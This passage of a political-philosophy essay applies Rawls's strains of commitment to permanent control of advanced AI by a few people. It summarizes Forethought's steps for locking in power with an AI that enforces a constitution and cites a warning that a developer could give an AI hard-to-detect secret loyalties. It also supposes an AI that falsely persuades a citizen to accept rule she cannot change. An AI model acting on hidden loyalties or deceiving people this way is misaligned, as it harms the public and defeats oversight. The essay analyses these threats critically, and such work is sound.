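Changing the officeholders doesn't help everyone. A woman who shares her views with only a twentieth of the population may lose every important vote of her life, and Rawls never promises that each citizen will sometimes win. But she loses because she hasn't persuaded enough people. In the thousand-person society, she needs 500 others to agree with her, and although that may be unlikely, it is possible. Under concentrated control, she couldn't win even if everyone without a say agreed with her.

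It is also unclear how to state a principle that gives certain people permanent power. Rawls requires principles to be general, so they may not identify anyone by name or by what he calls a "rigged definite description." This rules out "Pericles decides what the AI does." "Whoever first builds the most capable AI may keep control of it" names nobody and might qualify, though it comes close to rewarding people for being able to overpower everyone else. Even if it qualifies, the parties would be appointing permanent rulers without knowing anything about their character. A bad first choice matters much less when voters can remove the government.

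### How AI could keep the same people in power

Past rulers died, misjudged their enemies, and left power to heirs who wanted something else. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that AGI could remove most of these causes of change. He relies heavily on *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. *AGI and Lock-in* defines a feature of society as becoming locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards.

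Forethought summarizes how a dominant power could lock in a constitution:

1. It trains an AI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives that AI the means to do so. Police and military robots obey the constitution, and they stop anyone from building robots that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
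4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that the working versions still have the same goal.

The last step would be like bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court. The comparison isn't entirely reassuring, because the constitution they defended protected slavery.

Controllers could write their own authority into such a constitution. They might also live to keep it indefinitely if AI led to treatments for aging or digital copies of people. Forethought imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Controllers who died would not need to win over their successors if they left power to AI systems that shared their goals exactly.

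The same technology could protect a democracy. An AI enforcing a constitution that required a vote every four years would make it very hard for anyone to cancel an election. The technology could make principles permanent as readily as rulers, and someone has to choose what the AI will enforce.

The controllers could make their power permanent by repeatedly extending a temporary hold on it. Forethought calls this lock-in escape velocity. Leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty. This works indefinitely only if each period is safer than the one before. If the controllers have a 10 percent chance of losing power in every period, they will more likely than not have lost it by the end of the seventh, after 1,270 years. If they instead halve the risk each period, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, they have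 about an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

Nobody knows which of these is more realistic. Forethought isn't confident that the necessary developments will occur, and it notes that a dictator might choose to give up power. But it thinks a dictator would be less likely than other people to rethink his values, because he would never have to hear an opposing argument. Holden Karnofsky argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he lists this among the weakest parts of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy." *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on what happens to ordinary people when the powerful no longer need them, predicts that AI will develop gradually enough for several powers to remain, which would make rule by one group less likely.

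These doubts matter a lot for claims about billions of years, but the woman needs to know about her own lifetime. If the controllers ruled for 120 years and then fell, their rule would have been permanent for her and probably for her daughter. She also couldn't make the promise easier by expecting the arrangement to collapse. Like the gambler who plans to get his money back, she would be agreeing to a result she counted on not having to live with.

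### Why people would withdraw rather than rebel

People put up with a great deal when they expect it to end. A man who hates his government may still think of the country as his, because he plans to help vote the government out. If the controllers are permanent, he loses this reason for patience. Even if they are wise, he still objects to never being able to replace them.

Rawls describes two reactions to excessive strain. One is a readiness to protest violently when the occasion arises, but against an AI-run army no occasion would arise. The other, withdrawal, doesn't require a chance of success. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls expects something like it in democracies where private money pays for politics. When poorer citizens can't exercise a fair degree of influence, they "withdraw into apathy and resentment." Those citizens still have votes and could, in principle, change how their country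 finances its elections. People under permanent controllers would have even less reason to stay involved.

Rawls also thinks that without some wider political attachment, people become isolated in their smaller associations, and their affection may not extend beyond family or a narrow circle of friends. A town under concentrated control could have excellent choirs, crowded cafés and a popular boat club, even though hardly anyone there had thought about the justice of their society for years. A visitor would probably think that everyone was doing well, and would be right about many of them.

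The visitor couldn't infer from the calm that people were honoring the arrangement. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that they are. In a country where unhappy citizens can strike, protest and vote, she might expect to find calm 90 percent of the time if people honor their arrangement and 30 percent of the time if they don't. Finding calm should then raise her estimate to 75 percent. Where resistance is hopeless, she should expect calm whether or not people honor the arrangement, so finding it should leave her estimate at 50 percent.

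The controllers could survey people anonymously, and they might sincerely want to know the answers. A survey would be better evidence of what people think than the absence of protest. But a person has little reason to think hard about a question when her answer will change nothing. Rawls says that plebiscites held whenever it suits those in office are not enough for representative government, and a survey that the controllers may ignore gives people even less influence.

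Permanence might also make the strain easier to bear. People often suffer most while they still have something to fight over, and a firm refusal can be a relief. Few people spend their lives fighting old age, and people who have accepted that they will die often live well.

Accepting death, however, doesn't require believing that death is just. Honoring concentrated control means affirming it as right, and a person can give up all hope of changing it without coming any closer to affirming it. Control also differs from death because people maintain it: the controllers could share their authority at any time and choose not to. Someone who comes to see their rule as a fact of nature may feel calmer, but she has stopped treating it as something that people are responsible for and have to justify.

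### People who inherit the arrangement

If concentrated control lasted a thousand years and the population stayed the same size, the founding generation would make up about 3 percent of everyone who lived under it. The parties don't know which generation they belong to, and Rawls says they must choose principles they are prepared to live with in any generation. So they should think mostly about people born into an arrangement that others had already settled.

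Those people would lack several things that might reconcile the founders to their position. The founders might have voted for the arrangement in a referendum. They would remember being poorer, so they could see the transfers as something they received in exchange for giving up their say. If a fair lottery had chosen the controllers, each founder would have had a chance of winning. A girl born two hundred years later would have had no vote, no memory of being poorer, and no chance in the lottery. Her income would be what everybody has, and she may find it odd to hear it called compensation.

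Rawls thinks the parties would not gamble on probabilities they had merely guessed, because they would want their decision to seem responsible to their descendants, and "we are more reluctant to take great risks for them than for ourselves." They may take such a risk only if they can't avoid it, or if objective information suggests gains so large that their descendants would think it irresponsible to have refused, even if taking it turned out badly.

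The exception for very large gains could help the defender of concentrated control. Suppose the controllers' AI would cure every childhood cancer. Descendants who would otherwise have died at six might well think it irresponsible to refuse the controllers' rule. But the gain has to depend on that rule being permanent. Once the AI has found the cures, a survivor can ask why the controllers are still in charge, and past medical discoveries don't justify their staying. The exception also requires objective information, and nobody has experience of a society under permanent rulers with advanced AI.

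Rawls also imagines city-states that have always killed their prisoners of war and now agree to enslave them instead. He thinks this might be defensible as an improvement, since everyone runs a similar risk of capture, and he expects the states to abandon slavery later. But he specifies that the slavery is not hereditary, and says that nothing in the example could justify hereditary slavery. People with generous incomes and wide personal freedom are not slaves, but the example still suggests that people might accept a bargain for themselves in a dangerous situation and have no right to make it for their children.

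The controllers might try to solve this problem by shaping the children's preferences. Forethought expects that most beings created after AGI will be AI systems with designed preferences, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. It thinks the population of a future dictatorship would be more likely to endorse its ruler sincerely than to hate him in secret. Ordinary habituation can make people content, but designing their preferences could guarantee that they are.

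Rawls rejects this kind of consent when he discusses paternalism. He imagines a psychological process that would convert two people of different religions to each other's faith. Both would sincerely accept their new beliefs afterwards, but he holds that nobody may force the process on them, because later consent can't license an assault on someone's convictions. A child whose preferences the controllers chose before birth had no earlier convictions to assault, so the case isn't quite the same. But the parties want to protect people's capacity to judge their institutions for themselves, and designing people to approve of a particular institution defeats that purpose.

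### How reliable is the guarantee?

When a payment is guaranteed, the recipient can usually act if it doesn't arrive. A bank customer can sue, and a pensioner can vote against the government. The transfers are called guaranteed, but if the controllers cut the woman's income from 100 to 40, she could only remind them of their promise. *The Intelligence Curse* warns that when a single ruler is corrupt, or a later transfer of power fails, "there is no recourse." It adds that people very commonly seek power for generous reasons and then use it for themselves.

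A defender has a good technical objection to raising the possibility that the controllers will break their promise. Rawls's parties choose principles on the assumption that people will generally comply with them. They have to consider the worst position that a principle allows, and a principle that requires generous transfers doesn't allow anyone to go without. A broken promise would count against the controllers but not against the principle, since any principle looks bad if we imagine people violating it.

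A defender who assumes that everyone complies under concentrated control must assume the same under shared control. Voters would then also use the AI justly and carefully, which removes much of the reason for preferring concentrated control. Rawls also lets the parties use what they know about politics. They must be able to honor the agreement in all "relevant and foreseeable circumstances," and he observes that political power accumulates rapidly and that people who gain an advantage often use the state to secure it.

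The controllers could also reduce the transfers without openly breaking their promise, because the principle requires only that transfers be ample, and no court could overrule the controllers' judgment of what is ample. If the cost of defending the planet from asteroids rose, or the controllers came to believe that luxury was bad for people, they could lower the payment to 40 and sincerely call it ample. The worst position the principle allows therefore depends on how low a payment the controllers are willing to call ample.

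Permanence makes even a small risk serious. If the controllers had a one in a thousand chance of breaking their promise each year, a person who lives for eighty years would have about an 8 percent chance of seeing it happen, and over a thousand years the chance would be about 63 percent. Elected governments break promises much more often than this, but voters can replace them and restore the payments. Permanent controllers could keep a bad decision in place for as long as they wanted.

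None of this shows that the controllers would break their promise. They might be honorable people for whom the transfers were a trivial expense. But a party needs a reason to believe this before she knows who the controllers are, and a principle that lets whoever gains power first keep it doesn't give her one.

### Building the guarantee into the AI

The technology that could make the controllers permanent might also make the transfers permanent. The controllers could train the AI to pay everyone a fixed share of output, store copies of it, and reload the original to check that nobody had tampered with the AI. The recipients would then no longer depend on the controllers' character.

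The guarantee works only if the controllers can't change the AI's instructions. Otherwise, it is just another promise from them. An AI with instructions they can't change does at least one thing they don't decide, so they have given up some of their authority. But they would not have given it to anyone else, so the woman could count on her income and still be unable to do anything about the dam.

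A narrow guarantee would also be easy to get around. Suppose the AI pays each person 100 a year, whatever happens. The controllers could buy all the land and raise the rents, or decide that people who had moved their minds into computers were no longer persons. A guarantee that prevented this would have to cover prices and property, define who counts as a person, and protect the personal freedoms. Each addition would leave the controllers less to decide, until they resembled officials under a constitution, except that nobody could vote them out.

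Somebody would also have to apply the guarantee to particular cases. If the woman could complain to the AI that her rent broke the rules, and the AI could order the controllers to lower it, she would have a forum whose decisions bound them. Under concentrated control, no such forum exists. She still wouldn't have much of a say, because she could enforce only rules that others had written. But a guarantee reliable enough to let people promise in good faith would already have changed the arrangement, because it would bind the controllers.

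The recipients would need a way to know that the guarantee was real. Forethought suggests that two countries could enforce a treaty through AI systems if each could verify what the other's systems were built to do, which it thinks is possible in principle, given further progress in understanding how the systems work. Two countries with comparable AI could check each other's systems, but people without a say would have to rely on the controllers' experts and AI. 80,000 Hours warns that a developer far ahead of everyone else might give its AI secret loyalties, so that it appears to behave as intended but serves one person or small group, and that outsiders might find these loyalties very hard to detect. To inspect the most capable AI reliably, recipients would need independent experts and powerful AI systems of their own, and the controllers would have to tolerate both.

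Making the guarantee permanent would also make its mistakes permanent. A payment of 100 is generous now, but an economy growing by 3 percent a year would be about a thousand times larger after 234 years. By then, 100 might buy very little of what people considered normal. A fixed share of output avoids this mistake, and people don't have to foresee all the others if they can amend the constitution.

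### A trusteeship with an end date

Under a more modest proposal, the controllers would rule for twenty years and then hand the AI over to everyone. They might say that the arrival of advanced AI is too dangerous for slow collective decisions, and that sharing control will be safer once the most dangerous period has passed.

Rawls's theory can justify a temporary trusteeship more easily than permanent rule. He accepts that a society may have to give up some political liberty temporarily to reach conditions in which everyone can enjoy all the basic liberties. He even allows that unequal political liberty might have been permissible in the eighteenth century. But he requires people to make sure that the changes under way will eventually remove the justification for the restriction. A trusteeship could meet that condition, but permanent control fails it however well the controllers rule.

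Under a trusteeship, the woman would also make a different promise. She would have to affirm that a few people may decide for twenty years in order to bring about a society in which she has an equal say. She could see this as a sacrifice for something she wants for herself, and wouldn't have to accept that she should never have it. She would have a reason to follow public affairs in the meantime, since she would one day have to help run them.

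All of this depends on whether the controllers could extend their term. Forethought asks why people who have secured power for a while would not keep it a little longer, since power helps with almost any goal. After nineteen years, even conscientious trustees might see that the public was badly divided and conclude that handing over the AI just then would be reckless. They could reach the same conclusion five years later. Lock-in escape velocity describes this danger, in which each short extension makes the next one easier.

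| Strain | Permanent control | Trusteeship the controllers can extend | Trusteeship they cannot extend |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hope of reform | Lasts for life | People can only hope the controllers will leave | People can prepare for a known date |
| Children inherit the arrangement | Yes | Possibly | Only until the end date |
| No remedy for broken promises | Lasts for life | Lasts while the controllers stay | Ends when people can remove those in charge |
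| Lost standing | Lasts for life | Lasts while the controllers stay | Lasts for twenty years |

If the trustees could extend their term, the parties would have to ask whether people could honor an arrangement that might never end. Even if the trustees were 90 percent likely to leave on time, a person would have to be able to keep her promise if they stayed, so the difficulty wouldn't shrink by 90 percent. A party who couldn't promise to honor permanent control should hesitate to agree to a trusteeship that could become permanent.

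The end date would be credible only if something outside the controllers' power enforced it. The AI might stop obeying them on that day, provided that they couldn't retrain it and others could check. Other groups might hold keys that the AI needed to keep running, or have capable AI of their own. In each case, the controllers would be very powerful officials with a fixed term, and would never have had the final authority that defines concentrated control.

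A gradual handover would show people earlier whether the trustees will give up control. In the earlier voting example, the controllers lose their guaranteed majority when they go from 100 votes each to 98. Trustees could make that cut after the first year, then go down to 50 votes after ten years and one after twenty. If they refused to make the first cut, everyone would know nineteen years before the final date. This warning would help only if others could make the trustees comply, and it would be better to ensure that at the start than to discover in the first year that they couldn't.

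Some people would also not live to see the end of a twenty-year arrangement. A woman of thirty would have her say at fifty, but a man of seventy-five would probably die under the trustees unless medicine improved a great deal, so for him the arrangement would be permanent. He could still honor it more easily than control that never ended for anyone, because he could tell his grandchildren, with good reason to believe it, that they would have a say.

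## What happens to people who are provided for but have no say?

Nobody has lived under permanent controllers of advanced AI, so evidence about how people would react has to come from smaller cases, such as laboratory games that last half an hour, monarchies that share their oil and gas wealth, and communities that have won back control of their schools and police. Rawls's parties need such evidence because they can judge a promise only by what they know about people in general. Some of this evidence supports the case for concentrated control.

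### Being heard without deciding

The controllers answered the boat builder's letter kindly, then dammed her river anyway. They could do better by asking everyone in the valley for an opinion before each project, while still making the decision themselves. Psychologists call this chance to speak "voice," and people care about it even when it doesn't change the decision.

In 1990 the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave 179 undergraduates a task for which an experimenter set a work goal. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some could speak only afterwards, and others had no chance to speak. The students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest. But those who spoke when it was too late to change the goal still thought it fairer than those who couldn't speak at all did. A feeling of control explained some, but not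 all, of the benefit of speaking.

This helps the defender's case, because the controllers could easily offer hearings and courteous replies, and people might think much better of the arrangement because of them. But the students were judging a single goal in a single experiment, which did not test how people would feel after speaking for forty years to someone who never gave way.

Being allowed to speak can also leave people more dissatisfied than never having the chance. In the 1970s, Robert Folger and colleagues found that this could happen when people spoke up, received a poor result and then learned that their peers thought it unfair. Under generous concentrated control, speech is free, so people in the valley would soon learn whether their neighbors thought the dam was unfair.

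### What people pay to keep a decision

In an experiment published in 2014, the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz measured how much people value deciding for themselves. A participant could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or hand both choices to someone else. She had to state the lowest effort from the other person at which she would be willing to hand them over. At that level, keeping the decision and giving it up should have been equally attractive to her. Each option amounted to a gamble with known odds, and the researchers later had participants value the same gambles with no decision attached.

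If people cared only about money, the two gambles should have been worth the same. On average, the gamble in which they gave up the decision was worth about 17 percent more. Most participants had therefore demanded extra money to let someone else decide, even though deciding for themselves brought no further material benefit.

A defender of concentrated control can use this number to argue that the poorest would be more satisfied with the controllers' offer than with a say. In the example of the thousand people, shared control gives the poorest an income of 50. If a say were worth 17 percent of income, a person with 50 and a say would be about as satisfied as one with 58.5 and no say, and the controllers are offering 100.

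The number probably doesn't transfer neatly to citizens. The participants gave up one choice in a game and went home with their other rights intact. They also had full control over that choice, whereas a citizen has only a small share in a collective decision. She might value that share much less, since it rarely changes the outcome, or much more, since the outcome could affect nearly everything in her life. The experiment does show that many people value deciding for its own sake, but it doesn't support the idea that they value it above any amount of money.

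### Chosen rules and imposed rules

In the most useful of these experiments for the boat builder's case, some people got exactly the rule they wanted without having chosen it. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, divided 276 students at Brown University into groups of four and had them play a prisoner's dilemma in changing pairs. If both players cooperated, each earned 50 points, and if both refused, each earned 40. If only one refused, that player earned 60 and the other earned 10, so a player always earned more by refusing, whatever the other did. Over the first ten rounds, the students cooperated only 18 percent of the time.

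The groups then voted on a fine that would cut the 60 points to 48, so that students would no longer gain by refusing to cooperate with someone who cooperated. The computer chose at random whether to count a group's votes. If the votes did not count, it also chose at random whether to introduce the fine. It then told the students whether they had the fine and whether their votes had decided this.

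Among students who had voted for the fine, 82 percent cooperated in the next round when the vote had imposed it, but only 58 percent did when the computer had. Both groups got the fine they had voted for and played for the same points. Chance alone determined whether the vote or the computer made the decision.

Benevolent controllers might know people well enough to give them the policies they would have voted for. The result suggests that people would still cooperate with those policies less willingly than if they had chosen them. It doesn't suggest that they would reject the policies, since even the fine imposed by the computer raised cooperation a great deal.

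Among students who had voted against the fine, however, the vote made almost no difference at first. In the next round, 41 percent of them cooperated if the vote had brought in the fine and 42 percent if the computer had. A few rounds later, they cooperated more under the chosen fine than under the imposed one, which Dal Bó and colleagues attribute partly to their meeting others who cooperated, but the difference later faded. This suggests that a vote may do little to reconcile people to decisions they oppose, so a woman who loses every vote under shared control may feel little better about the results than if ten people had imposed them.

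The experiments in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's *Choosing Justice* (1992) came closer to the position of people who live partly on transfers. Some groups discussed principles for distributing income and had to agree unanimously on one, while the researchers imposed a principle on the others. Most groups that could choose preferred something like Waldron's guaranteed minimum, and hardly any chose Rawls's difference principle. Participants then earned money by correcting mistakes in texts. The highest earners paid taxes, and the lowest earners received transfers.

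| Participants | Corrections in the first round | Corrections in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients whose group chose the rule | 3.66 | 5.42 |
| Recipients under an imposed rule | 3.20 | 3.05 |
| Taxpayers whose group chose the rule | 7.51 | 8.32 |
| Taxpayers under an imposed rule | 7.52 | 8.17 |

By the last round, recipients who had helped choose the rule were making 77 percent more corrections than recipients under an imposed one. Helping to choose the rule made no significant difference for taxpayers. Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that a sense of unity from the discussion can't alone explain the difference among recipients, since both sets of recipients had performed similarly in the first round. The difference appeared only after people had worked and received transfers under the rule.

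This looks like withdrawal on a very small scale. Recipients under an imposed rule got their transfers like everyone else and didn't protest, but unlike the other recipients, they didn't start trying harder. However, only 21 recipients worked under an imposed rule, and they might have made fewer corrections because they were bored rather than alienated.

Recipients who agreed with the rule went from 2.55 corrections to 4.90, while those who disagreed with it fell from 3.33 to 2.73. The researchers couldn't assign opinions at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. An earlier article by the same researchers, *Choosing Justice in Experimental Democracies with Production*, gives more direct evidence about acceptance. Living under a redistributive rule did not reduce people's overall acceptance of it, particularly if they had helped choose it, and taking part made them more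 convinced of their preferences.

Later results are mixed. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, in *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed the effect of voting in the Brown data with a different statistical method. They then ran a new experiment in which people worked for pay that didn't depend on anyone else's effort, and voting had no such effect. But Kamei (2023), in *Free riding democracy and sacrifice in the workplace*, found that people solving problems together in teams of three worked more productively under rules they had chosen.

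One explanation for the difference is that choosing a rule matters most when people rely on one another to follow it. When people vote, each learns that the others took part in a common decision, which matters less when everyone works alone. If this is right, advanced AI might weaken the effect. People whose income came from machines wouldn't need their neighbors' cooperation to get paid, so they might care less about who had made the rules. They would also have fewer shared projects, a kind of isolation that Rawls worried about.

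### Standing by a choice made behind the veil

Researchers can also imitate part of the original position and test whether people keep to what they choose there. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant in a harvesting game. The assistant could prioritize the worst-off player or try to increase the group's total harvest. People who didn't yet know their own position in the game chose to help the worst off more often than people who did.

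They were also more likely to endorse their choice on reflection, even when they had learned how the AI would affect them and had a self-interested reason to change their minds. Fairness explained the pattern better than politics or attitudes to risk. This gives some support to Rawls's hope that people can choose without knowing their place and then keep to their choice.

However, this tested whether the well off would keep their promise, because players in good positions are the ones who lose if the AI helps the worst off. The result is therefore relevant to whether potential controllers could honor shared control, but it gives little evidence on whether people without a say could honor concentrated control. Giving up some of a harvest in a game is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the world's most capable AI. The researchers told PsyPost that they had studied AI under very specific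 circumstances and that results might vary with other applications, regions and cultures.

### Rich citizens with little power

Qatar is probably the closest existing case of generous transfers without political power. Its citizens pay no income tax, receive free schooling and health care, and mostly work in well-paid government jobs, while the emir appoints the government. In 2021 they elected 30 of the 45 members of a national legislative council for the first time. Three years later, the emir proposed going back to appointing all the members himself. According to the official result of a referendum, 90.6 percent of voters agreed, on a turnout of 84 percent.

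Qataris' support for giving up their vote is some evidence against the view that people hold on to a vote once they have one. The campaign was hardly open, since Qatar bans political parties and punishes criticism of the emir. But fear probably doesn't explain all the support. Many Qataris saw the 2021 election stir up quarrels between tribes, and they may sincerely prefer a ruler who stays out of them.

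Researchers have used list experiments to estimate how much of the reported support for other undemocratic governments is sincere. People say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Half of them get an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with it. Timothy Frye and colleagues used this method in Russia in 2015 and concluded that most of Vladimir Putin's very high approval was real. In China, Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues found that support for the Communist Party was over 90 percent when they asked directly, but at most about 70 percent in list experiments. Some people were hiding their views, but a majority may well have meant what they said.

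Bahrain is poorer than Qatar but also shares oil wealth with its citizens, and a Sunni royal family rules a mostly Shia population. In February 2011, as protests spread across the Arab world, the king announced a payment of 1,000 dinars, over $2,600, to every family. Large protests began in Bahrain a few days later. When the political scientist Justin Gengler surveyed Bahrainis in 2009, he found that whether they were Sunni or Shia predicted their political loyalties much better than their economic circumstances did. Money seems to have won little loyalty from people who thought the state belonged to someone else.

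Neither country is a clean test. Only about one in ten of Qatar's residents is a citizen, and most of the rest are migrants who don't receive the transfers and can't vote. Qatari citizens may feel privileged partly because so many people around them have less, whereas under concentrated control nearly everyone would be in the lowest political position. Many Qataris also have personal connections to the people who govern them, since the country is small and officials hear requests through families and tribes. And Gulf rulers still need some cooperation from their citizens.

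### Self-government and youth suicide

Evidence from western Canada, by contrast, suggests that communities suffer serious harm when they can't direct their own lives. The psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde compared youth suicide in nearly 200 First Nations communities in British Columbia from 1987 to 1992. They recorded whether each community had substantial self-government, was pursuing land claims, ran its own schools and its own health, police and fire services, and had facilities for preserving its culture.

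Among First Nations communities in British Columbia, those with more control over their own affairs had lower youth suicide rates. Self-government was most strongly associated with lower rates. Communities that had achieved it had about 18 suicides per 100,000 young people a year, compared with about 121 in those that hadn't. Chandler and Lalonde later found a similar overall pattern in data from 1993 to 2000.

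These differences are enormous, but they don't establish that self-government saved lives. A community with capable leaders and strong families may be both more likely to win self-government and less likely to have youth suicides. The numbers are also small. More than half the communities had no youth suicides in the first period, but even at the higher rate, a community with 100 young people would have about a 48 percent chance of going six years without one.

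A self-governing community may also get better care by running its own clinic, or become richer by controlling its land. Chandler and Lalonde thought the important factor was cultural continuity, a community's ability to connect its past with a future of its own. Canadian governments had taken children from these communities and suppressed their languages and ceremonies. Generous concentrated control, by contrast, would not interfere with people's languages, religions or families.

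Defenders of concentrated control could also use this evidence. The communities with low rates controlled their own schools and police, but not Canada's armed forces or central bank. If that kind of local control protects people, the controllers could allow it everywhere and keep control of only the most capable AI. The boat builder's town might then run its own affairs well, but the controllers could still take its river if they wanted it. The evidence gives a strong reason to protect local self-government, but it doesn't show whether local control is enough when someone else can always overrule it.

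### A world with nowhere else to look

Everyone in these studies knew of another way to live. Qataris can visit countries where people elect their governments, and First Nations communities could see neighboring communities running their own schools. A student who disliked an imposed rule could complain about it at dinner. Under worldwide concentrated control, people could not move to a country with a different arrangement, and after a few generations nobody would remember one.

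People who have never met anyone with a say, except the controllers, might be more content, since people mostly compare themselves with others they can see. They also can't easily tell whether they are missing something important. A party in the original position therefore has reason to be cautious about using today's reactions to predict those of people born in such a world. They might suffer much less than a Brown student would, for reasons that have little to do with whether the arrangement was fair.

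### Approving of what one can't change

Research on system justification suggests that people might come to approve of an arrangement because it is permanent. John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji, who introduced the idea in 1994, proposed that people are motivated to see the social arrangements they live under as fair, sometimes even when those arrangements put them at a disadvantage. An arrangement that can't be changed is easier to live with if it seems right.

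In 2010, Kristin Laurin, Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay told some participants that it would become harder to leave their country. Those participants were more inclined to attribute inequality between men and women there to real differences between the sexes than to unfairness in the system. In 2012, Laurin, Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons told people about new restrictions, such as lower speed limits. Compared with a comparison group, people judged a restriction more favorably if they thought it would definitely come into force, and less favorably if they thought it might still fail.

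If this holds on a larger scale, a trusteeship that might end could provoke more resentment than permanent control, because people would keep resisting a restriction they thought they could escape but accept one they knew they couldn't. The same effect would weaken the prediction that people under permanent controllers would withdraw, since some might embrace the arrangement instead.

The research has limits. Getting used to a speed limit is much easier than getting used to permanent rulers, and the experiments measured opinions only shortly after people had heard the news. In a 2013 study, Mark Brandt tested one of the theory's stronger claims, that disadvantaged people often defend the system more than advantaged people do, and found no consistent support for it in surveys of more than 150,000 people. Still, the general tendency is familiar, since many people complain about a new tax or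 a new boss and later can't remember why they objected.

A defender of concentrated control could argue that if people reliably come to approve of whatever they can't escape, making the control permanent would help give a person the confidence she needs to promise in good faith that she will affirm it. She would know that her mind would adjust.

But the same argument would allow her to promise almost anything. If being unable to escape an arrangement leads people to approve of it, they should come to approve of an inescapable caste system too, and perhaps a tyranny. Her confidence would come from knowing how people adjust to being trapped, and would depend very little on the content of the principle. The strains of commitment could then hardly ever count against a principle that was enforced well enough. For Rawls's test to rule out such principles, it has to exclude approval that people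 would have given to any arrangement they couldn't leave.

### Sour grapes and sensible compromises

The philosopher Jon Elster examined this kind of approval in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable in which a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when a person's wants adjust to what she can get without her being aware of it. The fox, for example, thinks he has learned something about the grapes. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

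Elster used the fable against utilitarians, who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. If people have stopped wanting what they can't have, their satisfaction may only reflect how little was available to them. As a rough check, he proposed that if someone wants to do something and is free not to do it, necessity can't have shaped her desire. A Qatari who could vote and prefers a monarchy passes this check, but a person born under permanent concentrated control can't, because she has never been free to have a say.

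Failing the check doesn't prove that her preference is adaptive. Many people who are free to take part in politics dislike it, and she might have disliked it anyway. But neither she nor anyone else could easily find out, since that would mean giving her a say and seeing whether she wanted to keep it.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader argues that people use the idea of adaptive preferences too freely, especially about poor women in other countries. Outsiders often mistake a woman's sensible compromise for an inability to choose for herself. A woman who defers to her husband's family may know exactly what she is giving up and accept it because the family protects her and her children. She is making the best of bad options, and calling her preferences adaptive can become an excuse for ignoring what she says. Khader thinks it is more useful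 to ask whether a preference is compatible with a person's basic flourishing and whether she would probably change it under better conditions.

If the boat builder says she is happy, a critic shouldn't condescend to her by replying that she only thinks so. Her good income, her workshop and her time with her daughter are real. She may also have considered revolt, seen that it was hopeless, and sensibly decided to enjoy her life.

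Taking her at her word doesn't show that she honors the arrangement, though, because to honor it she would also have to think it right. When she says "I'm happy with my life" or "This is the best I can get," she is only describing her life or judging her options. A woman who has made the kind of compromise Khader describes usually hasn't come to believe that it is right for her to have so few options, and she might immediately take a better one if someone offered it.

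The same distinction applies to surveys. Life satisfaction is important to measure, but someone who answers ten out of ten may still reject the principles of her society. Questions about support for a government come closer to measuring acceptance, but they don't cover whether it would be right for the respondent and all her descendants never to have a say.

### Support that rests on false beliefs

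Some of the contented people in these examples may sincerely believe that the controllers ought to rule. Whether that belief counts depends partly on why they hold it. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement*, Rawls hopes that a just society could do without ideology in Karl Marx's sense of false consciousness. In his view, citizens must have good reasons for believing the general facts that support their institutions, and those beliefs must not be illusions or delusions.

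Rawls takes the distinction between illusion and delusion from Marx. People under an illusion mistake surface appearances for reality. Marx thought this happened to workers when a market wage concealed their exploitation. A delusion is a false or unreasonable belief that people accept because they need it to play their part in society and the society needs them to have it.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Rose Hadshar imagines an America under concentrated control that still has elections. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who offers the nicest handouts wins, and people go along with this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape people's ideological commitments. A voter there who believed she was helping to govern the country would be mistaken.

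Suppose instead that the boat builder knows who rules, and tells herself that ordinary people are too foolish to vote on anything important. If she believes this mainly because she couldn't bear her position otherwise, it is a delusion. It is easy to fall into because it would explain the dam and give her a reason not to mind it.

Rawls thinks just institutions reduce people's need for ideological beliefs, because people can accept their place in society without them. He thinks freedom of thought also helps, since inquiry and reflection "tend over time, if anything does, to expose illusions and delusions." He admits that even full publicity can't guarantee a society without ideology.

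A defender of generous concentrated control can fairly point out that it keeps freedom of speech and conscience. People could read Rawls, found journals that criticized the controllers, and hold conferences on whether the arrangement was just. If they still approved after two hundred years of free debate, it would seem arrogant to call them deluded.

### When the controllers' AI does the persuading

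The strength of this reply depends on how people would inquire. Most would probably ask an AI, and the controllers would decide how the most capable AI answered. Hadshar thinks powerful people may deliberately create confusion and undermine the tools others use to understand what is happening.

Current AI systems can already change political opinions. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain, in which people discussed political issues with various AI models. Some ways of training and prompting a model made it considerably more persuasive but also tended to make it less accurate. The conversations were mostly short and about particular policies. An AI that had taught someone since she was four would have far more opportunity to influence her beliefs.

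Suppose the boat builder asks her AI whether it is right that she will never have a say. The AI might tell her, falsely, that every earlier attempt at shared control ended in disaster. If this persuaded her, her approval would rest on a false belief, and Rawls's condition would exclude it.

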